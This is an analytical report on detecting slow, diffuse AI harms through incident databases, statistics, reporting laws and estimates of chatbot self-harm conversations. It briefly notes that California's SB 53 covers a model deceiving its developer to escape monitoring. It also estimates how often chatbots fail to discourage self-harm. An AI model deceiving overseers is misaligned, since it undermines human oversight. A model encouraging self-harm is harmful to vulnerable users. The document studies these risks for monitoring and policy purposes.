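# Early signs of subtle manipulation and systemic risk from AI systems, and how to detect them

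## What a weak signal is and why silence proves little

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes cause harm in a single event, such as when a driverless car hits a pedestrian. They can also cause harm that doesn't happen at any one moment. A chatbot might leave millions of people slightly worse at judging what they read. Pricing programs might keep petrol a few cents dearer across a whole town. Trading programs that work in similar ways might all sell on the same bad day, although each had worked well on its own. Few people would report any of these problems early, because most would have no specific incident to describe.

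Researchers who want to catch such harms early have to look for them by searching chat logs, running experiments, following market prices and comparing people's work before and after an AI tool arrives. They hope to find weak signals, which are early, incomplete or ambiguous signs of a change that may become serious. It is easy to miss a real signal or imagine one that isn't there, and a method that guards against one mistake often makes the other more likely.

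### Where the idea comes from

The term comes from business strategy. The management scholar Igor Ansoff (1975), in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, started from the Arab oil embargo, which had caught many large companies unprepared. Most of them already had modern forecasting and planning systems, the lack of which commentators had blamed for earlier corporate crises. Planning needs definite information, so vague hints give a company nothing specific to plan with. But a company that waits for definite information may have little time left to use it, and it runs into one crisis after another. Ansoff proposed responding by degrees. While a sign is faint, the company takes cheap, reversible steps, such as watching more closely, and it commits more as it learns more.

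Ansoff graded signals by how much the observer knows, on five levels that Mankelwicz and Kitahara describe in *Numbers, quantification, and the amplification of weak strategic signals*. At level one, a manager senses a threat or an opportunity and knows little else. At level two, the manager knows where it comes from. Level three adds the nature, size and timing of the effects, level four the possible responses, and level five the likely outcome. A weak signal sits at level one or two. For example, a few teachers who feel that their pupils' essays have begun to sound alike are at level one. They reach level two if they learn that the pupils all use the same writing assistant, but they still do not know how far the essays have converged or whether it matters. Mankelwicz and Kitahara read Ansoff as worrying less that managers would miss such signs than that they would look into them too little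 and too late.

The concept of a weak signal "originally lacked an accurate definition", according to Holopainen and Toivonen in *Weak signals*, and later writers supplied dozens. Van Veen and Ortt (2021), in *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding*, reviewed 152 papers, found 68 that described what a weak signal is, and sorted the descriptions into 30 keywords. Most of the keywords appeared in a tenth of the descriptions or fewer. Van Veen and Ortt propose measuring weakness as distance from the observer's frame of reference, so the same fact can be a strong signal to one person and a weak one to another. Their example is Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, who saw the launch of the first iPhone and dismissed the phone as too expensive and inconvenient. He did not know about the subscription deals that would soon make it affordable. A warning can fail because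 people miss the sign or because, like Ballmer, they see it and don't understand what it means.

*Weak Signals from the Future* (2025), a guide from the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, adds that a weak signal is something that has already happened but strikes the observer as strange, even ridiculous. That seems to describe people's reactions well, but seeming ridiculous is a poor test of truth because mistaken ideas also sound ridiculous.

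### Incidents, hazards and harms without an event

Much of the vocabulary for AI failures comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an "AI incident" as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or failure of an AI system led to harm. The harm may be to physical or mental health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. If a chatbot recommends twice the safe dose of a medicine and the user falls ill, that is an incident. A hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to an incident. The chatbot's tendency to give the wrong dose is a hazard even before anyone asks about the medicine. If someone does ask and a pharmacist spots the error in time, the result is a near miss, which the paper classifies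 as a hazard.

Not everyone defines an incident this way. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of mostly news reports, counts near misses as incidents, while the European Union's AI Act requires reports only of serious harm that has already happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions and finds that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, although older high-risk industries collect them routinely. This matters for early warning because a near miss provides much of the same information as an accident, without the injury.

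Diffuse harm is spread so thinly over people or time that no single instance stands out. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a credit-scoring model that penalises the residents of certain postcodes in a country where the press does not publish in English. No borrower can afford to pursue the matter, and no journalist reports it. The lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

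The OECD definition can cover a case like this because it includes a series of events as well as a single one. Perset and Aranda say explicitly that small incidents can add up to a serious one and that harm from several AI systems interacting also counts. But counting incidents is difficult, and Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether harm from one model to many people is one incident or many. Some harms are hard to measure even in a single person, and OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives psychological and reputational harm as examples.

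Counts also mean little without a measure of exposure, which Mengesha and colleagues define as the opportunity for harm to occur. Suppose a translation app draws 20 complaints about dangerous errors one year and 40 the next. If people used it three times as much in the second year, complaints per use fell by a third. A raw count can rise because people use the system more, because each use does harm more often, or because people report harm more often, and outsiders can't tell which from the count alone. Companies seldom publish usage figures, so analysts often rely on a proxy, a measurable substitute for what they want to know. For example, they might multiply the share of surveyed adults who have encountered a scam by the adult population.

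Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, often without the person noticing. A travel assistant persuades when it compares two hotels fairly and recommends one, but it manipulates when it hurries the customer by falsely claiming that only one room is left. Human agency is people's ability to form their own judgments and shape what happens to them, individually or together. A town council that passes an AI-drafted budget without reading it gives up a little of that agency, perhaps harmlessly. Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that humanity could lose its influence over society through many such steps, without any takeover.

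Systemic risk is the risk that links or similarities between parts make a whole system fail. If every bank in a region screens loans with the same model, one error in it can cut off the same borrowers everywhere at once, and they have nowhere else to apply. (EU law uses the term more broadly, for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose AI models.)

### When a lack of reports is evidence of safety

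A lack of reports is evidence of safety only to the extent that harm would have produced reports. Mengesha and colleagues identify mistaking missing data for an absence of harm as one of the basic problems with AI incident counts.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a tutoring chatbot is harming pupils. If the harm is real, there is a 5% chance that anyone reports it within a year. If it is not, there is still a 1% chance of a mistaken report. A year passes without a report. The chance of that silence was 95% if the harm is real and 99% if it is not. Because the analyst began at even odds, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence) reduces to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.99), or about 49%, so the silence barely changes the analyst's estimate. If a real harm had a 95% chance of being reported, the same silence would lower the estimate to 0.05 / (0.05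 + 0.99), or about 5%, and the analyst could reasonably turn to other concerns.

| Chance that a real harm produces a report | Suspicion after silence | Suspicion after a report |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 83% |
| 50% | 34% | 98% |
| 95% | 5% | 99% |

*Each row starts from a suspicion of 50% and assumes a 1% chance of a false report.*

As the last column shows, when people rarely report a harm, silence is almost no evidence that the harm is absent, but a report is still substantial evidence of it, as long as false reports are even rarer. Waiting longer helps only a little. Ten silent years would lower the suspicion from 50% to about 40% if each year gave an independent chance of a report. The years are probably not independent, since whatever kept pupils and parents from noticing in the first year is likely to keep them from noticing in the tenth.

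To judge what a lack of reports means, it helps to know which row of the table the harm belongs to. A fatal crash involving a driverless car belongs near the bottom because it is sudden, leaves a wreck and is investigated by a regulator. The credit-scoring model belongs near the top. Before a harm reaches a public database, someone has to notice it, connect it with AI and report it, and slow, subtle harm to people with few resources can be missed at each step. Mengesha and colleagues expect such harm to be the least likely to be recorded.

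Reporting laws have done little to change this so far. As of May 2026, only the EU and California required reports of AI incidents, with a New York law due to take effect in 2027. California's law covers only a handful of developers and the most serious events, and the EU authorities that receive reports have no mandate to publish them. Outsiders may therefore not hear about a harm even when a company has reported it.

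Companies' own monitoring is not a reliable way to fill the gap either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, even though these were technical failures on systems that engineers were watching. For incidents with diffuse effects, Sidhu and colleagues think detection may depend entirely on reports from the people affected. Mengesha and colleagues doubt that people will report harm that is too thinly spread or too private, and recommend surveys and platform data instead. The second view seems more realistic, because a person who has lost a little judgment or paid a little too much usually has no way of knowing it.

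### False alarms

Because silence is such poor evidence, the natural remedy is to search for harm actively, for instance by running a program over chat logs to flag harmful conversations. But the program can also flag harmless ones. When harm is rare, these false alarms can far outnumber the correct flags, even if the detector is good.

Suppose a harm occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and a detector catches 95% of the harmful conversations but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only about 9% of those 10,940 flags would be correct. The detector is still useful, because a flagged conversation is about 87 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. But reporting the number of flags as the number of harms would overstate the problem about elevenfold.

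Human readers can check the flagged conversations. If they make mistakes at the same rates as the detector but independently of it, about 90% of the conversations that both flag will be harmful. That share falls if the same phrasing misleads both the readers and the detector. The readers also have to get through nearly 11,000 conversations, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that this kind of workload may grow as AI systems and their monitors multiply. A team under that pressure will be tempted to make the detector less sensitive, which would cause it to miss more real cases.

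An analyst who wants only the overall rate of harm can try to subtract the false flags instead of reading them. This works if the error rates are exactly right. Flags make up 1.094% of conversations, and (1.094 − 1) / (95 − 1) gives 0.1%, the true figure. But a small error in those rates can ruin the estimate. Suppose the detector really flags 0.9% of harmless conversations and the analyst believes it flags 1%. In a million conversations, it then raises 9,941 flags. The analyst would expect 10,000 even if no conversation were harmful, so he concludes that there is no harm and misses a thousand cases because he was wrong by a tenth of a percentage point. Mengesha and colleagues report that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives a similar caution about its own figures for rare conversations, where small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the reported numbers.

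### The objection that anyone can claim an invisible harm

People can abuse the argument that silence proves little. They can claim that AI is causing a subtle harm and, when no evidence turns up, reply that subtle harms leave none. Every failed search then seems to confirm the claim. A critic may fairly say that a whole field could rely on such claims indefinitely.

A claim of hidden harm counts only if the person making it says what investigators would observe if it were false. For example, someone might claim that a writing assistant narrows the range of opinions people express. Before anyone looks, they could predict that essays by people randomly assigned the assistant will differ from one another less than essays by people who write alone. If the two groups vary equally, the claim has failed. This test moves the claim from the top row of the table to the bottom one, because a real effect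 would very probably show up in the comparison.

"Very probably" applies only if the test is large enough to detect the predicted effect, so the prediction has to include the effect's size. An experiment with 20 people could easily miss a real narrowing, and finding nothing would then be uninformative. A proponent whose prediction fails may say that the effect takes years to appear. That could be true, but it is a new claim that needs its own test, and after several such revisions readers can reasonably lose patience.

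The same rule applies to people who say a system is safe. A company that has seen no sign of harm should be able to say where it looked and how likely it was to find something there.

Some claims will not pass either way because nobody yet has data that could settle them. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no figure for how much harm occurs when the plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred or when experts cannot agree on one. Such a claim remains open and does not count as partly confirmed.

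### What to ask of each case

When someone reports an early sign of harm, it helps to ask first what comparison the report rests on. A thousand worrying conversations might be many or few, depending on the total number of conversations and what the people involved would have done without the chatbot. A before-and-after comparison needs some reason to think nothing else changed in between.

How early a sign comes also matters. Some methods detect a risk in a simulation before anyone has used the system, while others find harm in records that are years old. A late finding can still be useful if the harm is continuing or the next system resembles the last, but it would have come too late for Ansoff's managers to take their cheap first steps.

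It also matters who can see the sign. Anyone can collect petrol prices, but chat logs are usually private. The company that holds them may be the only party able to examine them, and it may have commercial reasons not to publish what it finds. An early sign visible only inside one company warns the public only if someone there recognises it, has the authority to act on it, and does so.

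## What incident databases miss: a test against driverless-car collisions

Most public information about harm from AI comes from news stories. Two databases collect these stories, and people often quote their totals as a measure of how dangerous AI is becoming. Booth (2026) wrote in *Time* that reports of AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Harm rose at the same rate only if the share of harms that get reported stayed the same, and for most kinds of AI nobody can check whether it did. Driverless cars in California are an exception, because state law requires companies testing them to report every collision, whether or not the press covers it.

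### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to submit articles, such as one about a chatbot that gave dangerous advice. A human editor then decides whether each article describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. By mid-2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The record therefore depends heavily on what those people happen to read.

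Editors' choices also affect what the database contains. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 entries added between May and July 2026, which took the numbering to 1,618. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around its election and searched back through the local press for earlier cases. Kosovo almost certainly does not account for a tenth of the world's AI harm, and other small countries might have a similar number of entries if someone searched their newspapers as carefully. The same batch includes an allegation that Kalibrate's pricing software helped Californian petrol stations coordinate higher prices, an incident the database dates to June 2022, about four years before the entry appeared.

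The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor depends much less on people. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Large language models then sort the events that involve AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. They read a summary of each event, then the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label among its articles. An article published more than four days after the event will probably enter the monitor as a separate event, so a long court case can become several entries. A harm that never makes news on any particular day may produce no entry.

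This process yields far more entries. OECD's *AIM* (2025), the monitor's live page, listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and about 19,533 by early December, an increase of more than 30 a day. Many of these are not harms. Earlier in the year, Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,312 hazards among 14,530 entries, and some hazards are only opinions. The hazards filed in September included a speech in which the head of the Australian bank ANZ warned of job cuts, and an argument about whether AI could halve the price of Bitcoin. Either warning might turn out to be a weak signal, but counting thousands of them does not measure harm.

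The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This measure adjusts for journalists' growing interest in AI but not for the growing use of AI. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that coverage is rising for some, falling for others and fluctuating for the rest. Coverage of a theme might fall because the harm has become rarer, or because it has become so common that journalists no longer consider it news.

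### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe how an incident reaches a database as a funnel with six filters. Someone must be able to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, make a record that survives, and disclose that record to somebody who reports it. The database must then capture the report, and the case must fall within its scope.

We can compare how incident databases would handle two hypothetical harms. In the first, a robotaxi hits a pedestrian at a busy crossing. In the second, a program that screens job applications gives people over 50 slightly lower scores, so each of them misses a few interviews a year.

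A driverless-car collision is hard to overlook, and nobody doubts that the car was driving itself. The police write a report, the company has video, and reporters arrive the same day. A volunteer or a news service picks up the story, and every definition of an incident covers the collision.

The older applicants see only rejections, which look like any others. An applicant who suspects unfairness may blame the recruiter or her own CV before she blames the software. If she does suspect the software, the employer may already have deleted the scores. Even if she finds a lawyer, the case may stay out of the database because the company settles on condition that she keeps quiet. A newspaper report may not get the case into the database either, if it is in a language that few of the database's contributors read, or if it covers bias in hiring generally, with no date, employer or victim that an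 editor could use to record a specific incident.

A case must pass all six filters, so the losses compound. The rates below are invented to show the arithmetic, and each applies only to cases that passed the previous filter.

| Filter | Robotaxi collision | Biased screening program |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 99% | 10% |
| Attribution | 95% | 30% |
| Recording | 99% | 50% |
| Disclosure | 95% | 20% |
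| Capture | 90% | 50% |
| Scope | 100% | 80% |
| All six | 80% | 0.12% |

If both harms happened equally often, the database would hold about 660 collisions for every case of biased screening. No single filter explains most of that gap. Better editors and wider definitions would help only with the 3% of screening cases that get past detection and attribution. Even if every later step worked perfectly, the database would still miss the other 97%.

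The filters can also create false trends. Suppose more job applicants begin to suspect software after a famous lawsuit, and attribution rises from 30% to 60%. The number of recorded cases would double even though employers treated applicants no worse than before.

### What the categories show about slow harm

If the filters work this way, databases should contain few harms that build up slowly across an economy. The MIT AI Incident Tracker allows a rough check. It uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause and severity, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, and its scheme divides risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. In an earlier version, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, the domain for socioeconomic and environmental harm had no more than three incidents in any year from 2015 to 2025, so at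 most 33 in total. An undated tally by the AI Incident Database, which uses the same seven domains, lists 283 incidents under malicious use and 261 under failures of AI systems.

The written findings in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's current tracker cover fraud, fake images and voices, and unreliable systems. They include no figures for loss of human agency or for risks from interactions between AI systems, although the Initiative's scheme has a subdomain for each. Readers have to filter the tracker's interactive chart to get those figures.

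The filters would keep this count low even if such harm were common, so the low count is weak evidence that the harm is rare. The count also depends on how the classifier categorizes incidents. Atherton grouped five of the entries from May to July under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms, more than the earlier tracker had for any full year. One of the five is an allegation that Meta's AI-assisted layoffs disproportionately affected employees on protected leave. A classifier that must choose a single domain could reasonably put that case under discrimination, which would exclude it from the economic total.

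Nobody yet knows how reliably the tracker's model makes such choices. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two human reviewers and eight language models classified the same ten incidents. The humans' agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After the researchers clarified the instructions, the best model matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on all five classification schemes. But they had used the same ten incidents to improve the instructions, and only one came from the socioeconomic domain. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would recognise a slow economic harm.

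### News reports against compulsory ones

To find out what news-based records miss, researchers need a second record that does not depend on the news. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one from California, where companies that test driverless cars must report any collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. They must also report each year how many miles their cars drove autonomously.

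Abraham and colleagues compared the monthly number of driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database (75 incidents, covered by 565 news reports) with the monthly number of collision reports in the state (793 in total). The news data include other states and some human-supervised Teslas, so the two series would not match exactly even if journalists missed nothing. But if news is a useful guide, months with more collisions should usually have more news incidents.

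The two series were only weakly related. From January 2019 to February 2025, the period both cover, their correlation was 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 that they have no linear relationship. Because news can arrive late, the researchers also shifted one series against the other by up to six months in each direction. The highest correlation, at a shift of two months, was 0.199, and no shift gave a statistically significant result. A close match is harder to get because the monthly counts are small. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions.

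An official may not need exact numbers, and might settle for knowing whether a harm is spreading or under control. Abraham and colleagues therefore borrowed the idea of phases from epidemiology. Their six phases are:

- no evidenced occurrence
- rare occurrence
- rapid expansion, without effective controls
- endemic and unmitigated, when the harm persists at a high level
- endemic and mitigated, when it persists but controls contain it
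- rare and mitigated

A simple rule assigns each month to a phase according to the level of incidents and their recent trend. The researchers applied the rule to each series separately and found that the assigned phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible, which gives (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

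This comparison is a little harsh on the news. In 46 of the months the database had no incident, and the rule automatically labels such a month "no evidenced occurrence". The collision record never receives that label, because at least one collision happened every month. Agreement therefore could not have exceeded 46%. In the 39 months that did have a news incident, the phases matched about a third of the time. (These figures come from the paper's total of 85 months, which is itself puzzling, since January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74.)

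The turning points are a better test of early warning. Abraham and colleagues used an algorithm to look for structural breaks, points where a series changes and stays changed. The algorithm divides the series into stretches with different averages, and adds a break only if it improves the fit by more than a fixed penalty.

| Break | In collision reports | In news incidents |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Yes | No |
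| February 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| December 2021 | Yes | No |
| October 2022 | No | Yes |
| August 2023 | Yes | No |
| November 2024 | Yes | Yes |

The news series missed three of the five breaks in the collision record and had one that the collision record lacked. Abraham and colleagues think the missed breaks probably reflect changes in testing during the pandemic and the withdrawal of Cruise, one of the two companies with the most reported collisions. The Cruise explanation fits only loosely, because the company suspended operations in October 2023, two months after the nearest break.

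Cruise's own figures are clearer. The company stopped operating its driverless cars after one struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet, and its collision reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The news series rose slightly over the same months because the event attracted so much coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but anyone relying on the news would have had no sign that one of the state's largest driverless fleets had stopped operating.

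Collision reports are also an imperfect measure of harm, because they count a scraped bumper and a badly injured pedestrian equally. A newspaper can reasonably ignore the first and investigate the second, so news incidents might track serious injuries better than they track collisions. The study did not test this, but it does show that the number of news stories is a poor guide to how often driverless cars crash. Crashes are among the easiest AI harms to report, so news counts are probably no better at showing when hiring software changed.

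The mileage reports supply the distance driven, which neither incident series contains. Driverless cars covered 23.4 million autonomous miles in California between December 2020 and November 2024, and the database has 39 incidents from that period, or 1.67 per million miles. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat while the rate per mile gradually fell. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that more driving, not more dangerous driving, kept the number up. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because a trend of that size would appear about 27% of the time if the rate were not changing, and the incidents come from several states while the miles come only from California.

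Abraham and colleagues propose that panels of experts read the incident reports instead of relying on the counts. They tried this and picked out three important moments: Waymo's first recorded collision in 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 as the company expanded, and the dragging in October 2023. They argue that the last two bracket the period of greatest risk in the collision data. This is encouraging but a weak test, because they also had the collision data. It would be more convincing if experts who had never seen those data picked the same dates.

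### A deepfake warning a year early?

No state agency counts deepfakes, the fake images, video and voices made with AI, so Abraham and colleagues tried to correct the news record with statistics. The AI Incident Database has 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The monthly count stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. The corrected count shifted upwards in March 2022, about a year before the surge, which looks at first like the kind of early sign a regulator would want.

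The correction needs a measure of exposure, and nobody knows how many people make deepfakes. As a proxy, Abraham and colleagues used stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star is a kind of public bookmark. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake and voice-cloning tools, and halved the weight of each star every 24 months to allow for tools going out of date. Google searches for "deepfake" stood in for media attention. A regression then estimated how many incidents to expect each month, given the stars, the searches and a smooth trend over time. The excess risk for a month is

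log(recorded incidents / expected incidents).

If the model predicts four incidents and the database has four, the excess is zero. If the database has six, the excess is log(1.5), or about 0.41. The researchers ran their break-finding algorithm on this excess.

They also varied the settings. The series rose from a low level to a higher one each time, but the date of the rise was much less consistent.

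| Setting | Start of the higher-risk period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | March 2022 |
| Stars lose half their weight in 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
| Stars lose half their weight in 24 months, re-estimated | September 2021 |
| Lower penalty for adding breaks | January 2023 |

These dates span 16 months. With the last setting, the higher-risk period begins just as the raw count surges, so there is no early warning. The third row is also awkward because it uses the same 24-month figure as the main analysis but gives a date six months earlier.

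Abraham and colleagues link the break in March 2022 to the release of two easy-to-use face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. But their appendix says Roop set off a "viral explosion" in 2023, which could explain the later surge but not a change in 2022.

There are good reasons to doubt the proxy. A star shows that a programmer found a tool interesting, but it does not measure how often people used the tool or whether they used it to deceive. Commercial apps that do not publish their code have no stars. The eight tools were the leading ones as of December 2025, so a tool that mattered in 2019 and later disappeared would be missing. The problem is most visible at the end of the series. From February to September 2025 the database had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period, yet the excess risk was close to its long-run average because the number of stars had grown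 so quickly. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or the proxy had simply grown faster than the incidents.

The regression has a setting for how widely monthly counts scatter around the expected number. The researchers did not use the best-fitting value because, they explain, low values left too little variation for the break-finding algorithm to work with. They report that the overall pattern holds at four different values, which makes the rise more credible but does not establish when it happened.

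Even a precise date would not have been a warning, because the regression estimated what was normal in 2022 from the whole series, including the surge of 2023. An analyst in March 2022 would not have had the later data. To show that the method can warn people in time, someone would have to run it month by month, using only the information available at each point, and count its false alarms. For now, the safest conclusion is that deepfake incidents rose to a lasting higher level between late 2021 and early 2023, and the uncorrected counts already suggest most of that.

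### What the law requires companies to report

California's collision rule produced a better record than the news did. AI reporting laws might do the same for other harms, though they mainly affect the filter of disclosure. If a law made companies disclose every case of biased screening they had on record, 0.6% of cases would reach the database under the invented pass rates above, up from 0.12%. The law would help only with the kinds of harm that fit its definition of an incident.

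The three main laws use narrow definitions. Sidhu and colleagues set out the wording of each. The EU's AI Act requires a report of any "serious incident", which means that an AI system has led to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

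Under California's SB 53, which binds only a few leading developers, a "critical safety incident" includes catastrophic harm, as well as death or injury resulting from loss of control over a model or from theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make it work). It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The deception need not cause harm, so the law covers some warning signs, but only for the most extreme dangers.

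New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version would have tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to a billion dollars in damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said the deadline for reports was 72 hours.

| Law | Deadline | Status in December 2026 | Biased screening program |
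|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Law since 2024, with duties phased in | Covered, if the provider finds out |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force | Not covered |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 | Not covered |

The EU's definition would cover the screening program, even though nobody died and each applicant lost only a little, because the act treats recruitment software as high-risk and age discrimination in hiring breaches EU equality law. But a provider can report only what it knows, and it will see the discrimination only if it compares scores by age. The act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it does not specify how to analyse the data. A provider could therefore collect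 plenty of data without ever comparing scores by age.

The case falls far short of qualifying in California or New York, because the vendor is probably not a frontier developer and no one has been killed or injured. A chatbot that gradually weakened its users' judgment would probably fall outside all three laws, because even the EU's definition requires serious harm to health or a breach of specific obligations.

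There is a good case for keeping the definitions narrow. A company facing fines needs to know when it must report, and "a death" is much easier to recognise than "a loss of judgment". Broad duties could also overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million conversations a day and one in 10,000 leaves the user slightly misinformed. Reporting each one would mean 50,000 reports a day, and someone would have to find the serious cases among them. The burden would also be greater for small companies relative to their size, and cautious lawyers might advise them to report everything.

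Abraham and colleagues would rather widen the EU duty to all types of incident, with clear triggers, deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days, and legal protection for companies that disclose near misses. The legal protection seems sensible, but one suggested trigger, "any unwanted harm to legal rights", would be hard for companies to apply consistently. California's collision rule works partly because collisions are easy to recognise, so the state can require companies to report every one without much argument about what counts.

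The rule also requires companies to report mileage, and that requirement may be easier to extend to other kinds of AI. A hiring-software company could report how many applications it scored and how the scores differed by age group, without first deciding whether anything had gone wrong. Regulators could then look for the pattern themselves. This would make slow harm easier to detect and attribute, the two steps at which most of it goes unrecorded, and the definition of an incident could stay narrow.

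It would still require agreement on what to measure, which does not exist yet. Mengesha and colleagues say that nobody has validated a method for monitoring AI systems after release, citing a 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). Until someone validates one, lawmakers can require companies to look for slow harms but cannot specify with much confidence how to find them.

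## Chatbots and self-harm: estimating a harm that few reports record

People who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may tell nobody else. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, confided in ChatGPT before her death but not in her therapist, parents or best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). In a US survey, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 19.2% of adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63.3% of those had told no one about it. If the chatbot answers badly, only the user and the company have a record of the answer, and the user may see nothing wrong with it.

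Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often this happens in the United States and whether it is becoming more common. Because there are almost no incident reports to count, they combined percentages published by OpenAI with figures on how many people use chatbots. They show enough of their working for others to redo the calculation and see which parts affect the result.

### A question precise enough to answer

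The method starts with a "monitoring question" that has four parts. The subject is who or what is at risk, here conversations between US users and chatbots. The opportunity is what exposes the subject to the harm, here a user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is the thing to count, here a chatbot encouraging such thoughts or acts, or failing to discourage them. The timeframe is a calendar year, and the study compares 2024 with 2025.

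This question is about the number of conversations, not deaths or injuries. It groups a chatbot that encourages self-harm with one that sympathises and never steers the user away from it. A question about teenagers who died would be closer to what most people fear, but there would be very few cases to count.

The analyst then estimates two numbers for each year, the harm (how many risk events) and the exposure (how many opportunities for one). Mengesha and colleagues sort the ways of doing this into four tiers:

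- Tier 1: read the number from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash filings.
- Tier 2: combine partial sources and proxies.
- Tier 3: ask experts for a plausible range.
- Tier 4: give no estimate, because the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of a hundred.

The final verdict gets the confidence level of its weakest estimate. In another case, wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition, the researchers found a few documented arrests a year and about 60,000 searches by federal agencies over several years. Nobody has counted searches by state and local police, and the two figures are four orders of magnitude apart, so they declined to give a verdict.

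### From 0.15% of users to 4 million conversations

The estimate for chatbots and self-harm is Tier 2 because no Tier 1 source exists. It starts from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users in December 2025, so 0.15% would be nearly 1.3 million people a week worldwide.

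The next step is to estimate how many Americans use any chatbot. In January 2024 ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users, about 18% of them in the United States, and it received roughly three-quarters of web traffic to the main AI services. That gives 140 × 0.18 / 0.75, or about 34 million people. The same calculation gives 243 million for December 2025. If 0.15% of 34 million people have one such conversation each week, they have about 220,000 a month. Adding up the months gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

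The last input is the share of these conversations in which the chatbot replies badly. Mengesha and colleagues assumed this was 60% until July 2025, 20% after GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August, and 8% after OpenAI updated it in October. They based these figures on OpenAI's test results.

| Period | Conversations (millions) | Assumed share with undesired replies | Harmful conversations (millions) |
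|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 | 60% | 2.4 |
| January–July 2025 | 5.4 | 60% | 3.2 |
| August–September 2025 | 2.5 | 20% | 0.5 |
| October–December 2025 | 4.4 | 8% | 0.4 |
| All of 2025 | 12.3 | 33% | 4.1 |

*The split within 2025 assumes that US users grew in a straight line from 72 million in January to 243 million in December. The published totals for 2025 are 12 million and 4 million.*

Harmful conversations rose by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%. Total harm is exposure multiplied by harm per exposure, so it can grow even as each conversation becomes safer, if exposure rises faster than harm per exposure falls. Mengesha and colleagues call a harm "mitigating" if exposure rises while harm per exposure falls. They call it "escalating" if harm per exposure rises while exposure rises or holds steady, "concentrating" if harm per exposure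 rises while exposure falls, and "receding" if neither is getting worse. The label "mitigating" is easy to misread without the totals, because a mitigating harm can still be very large.

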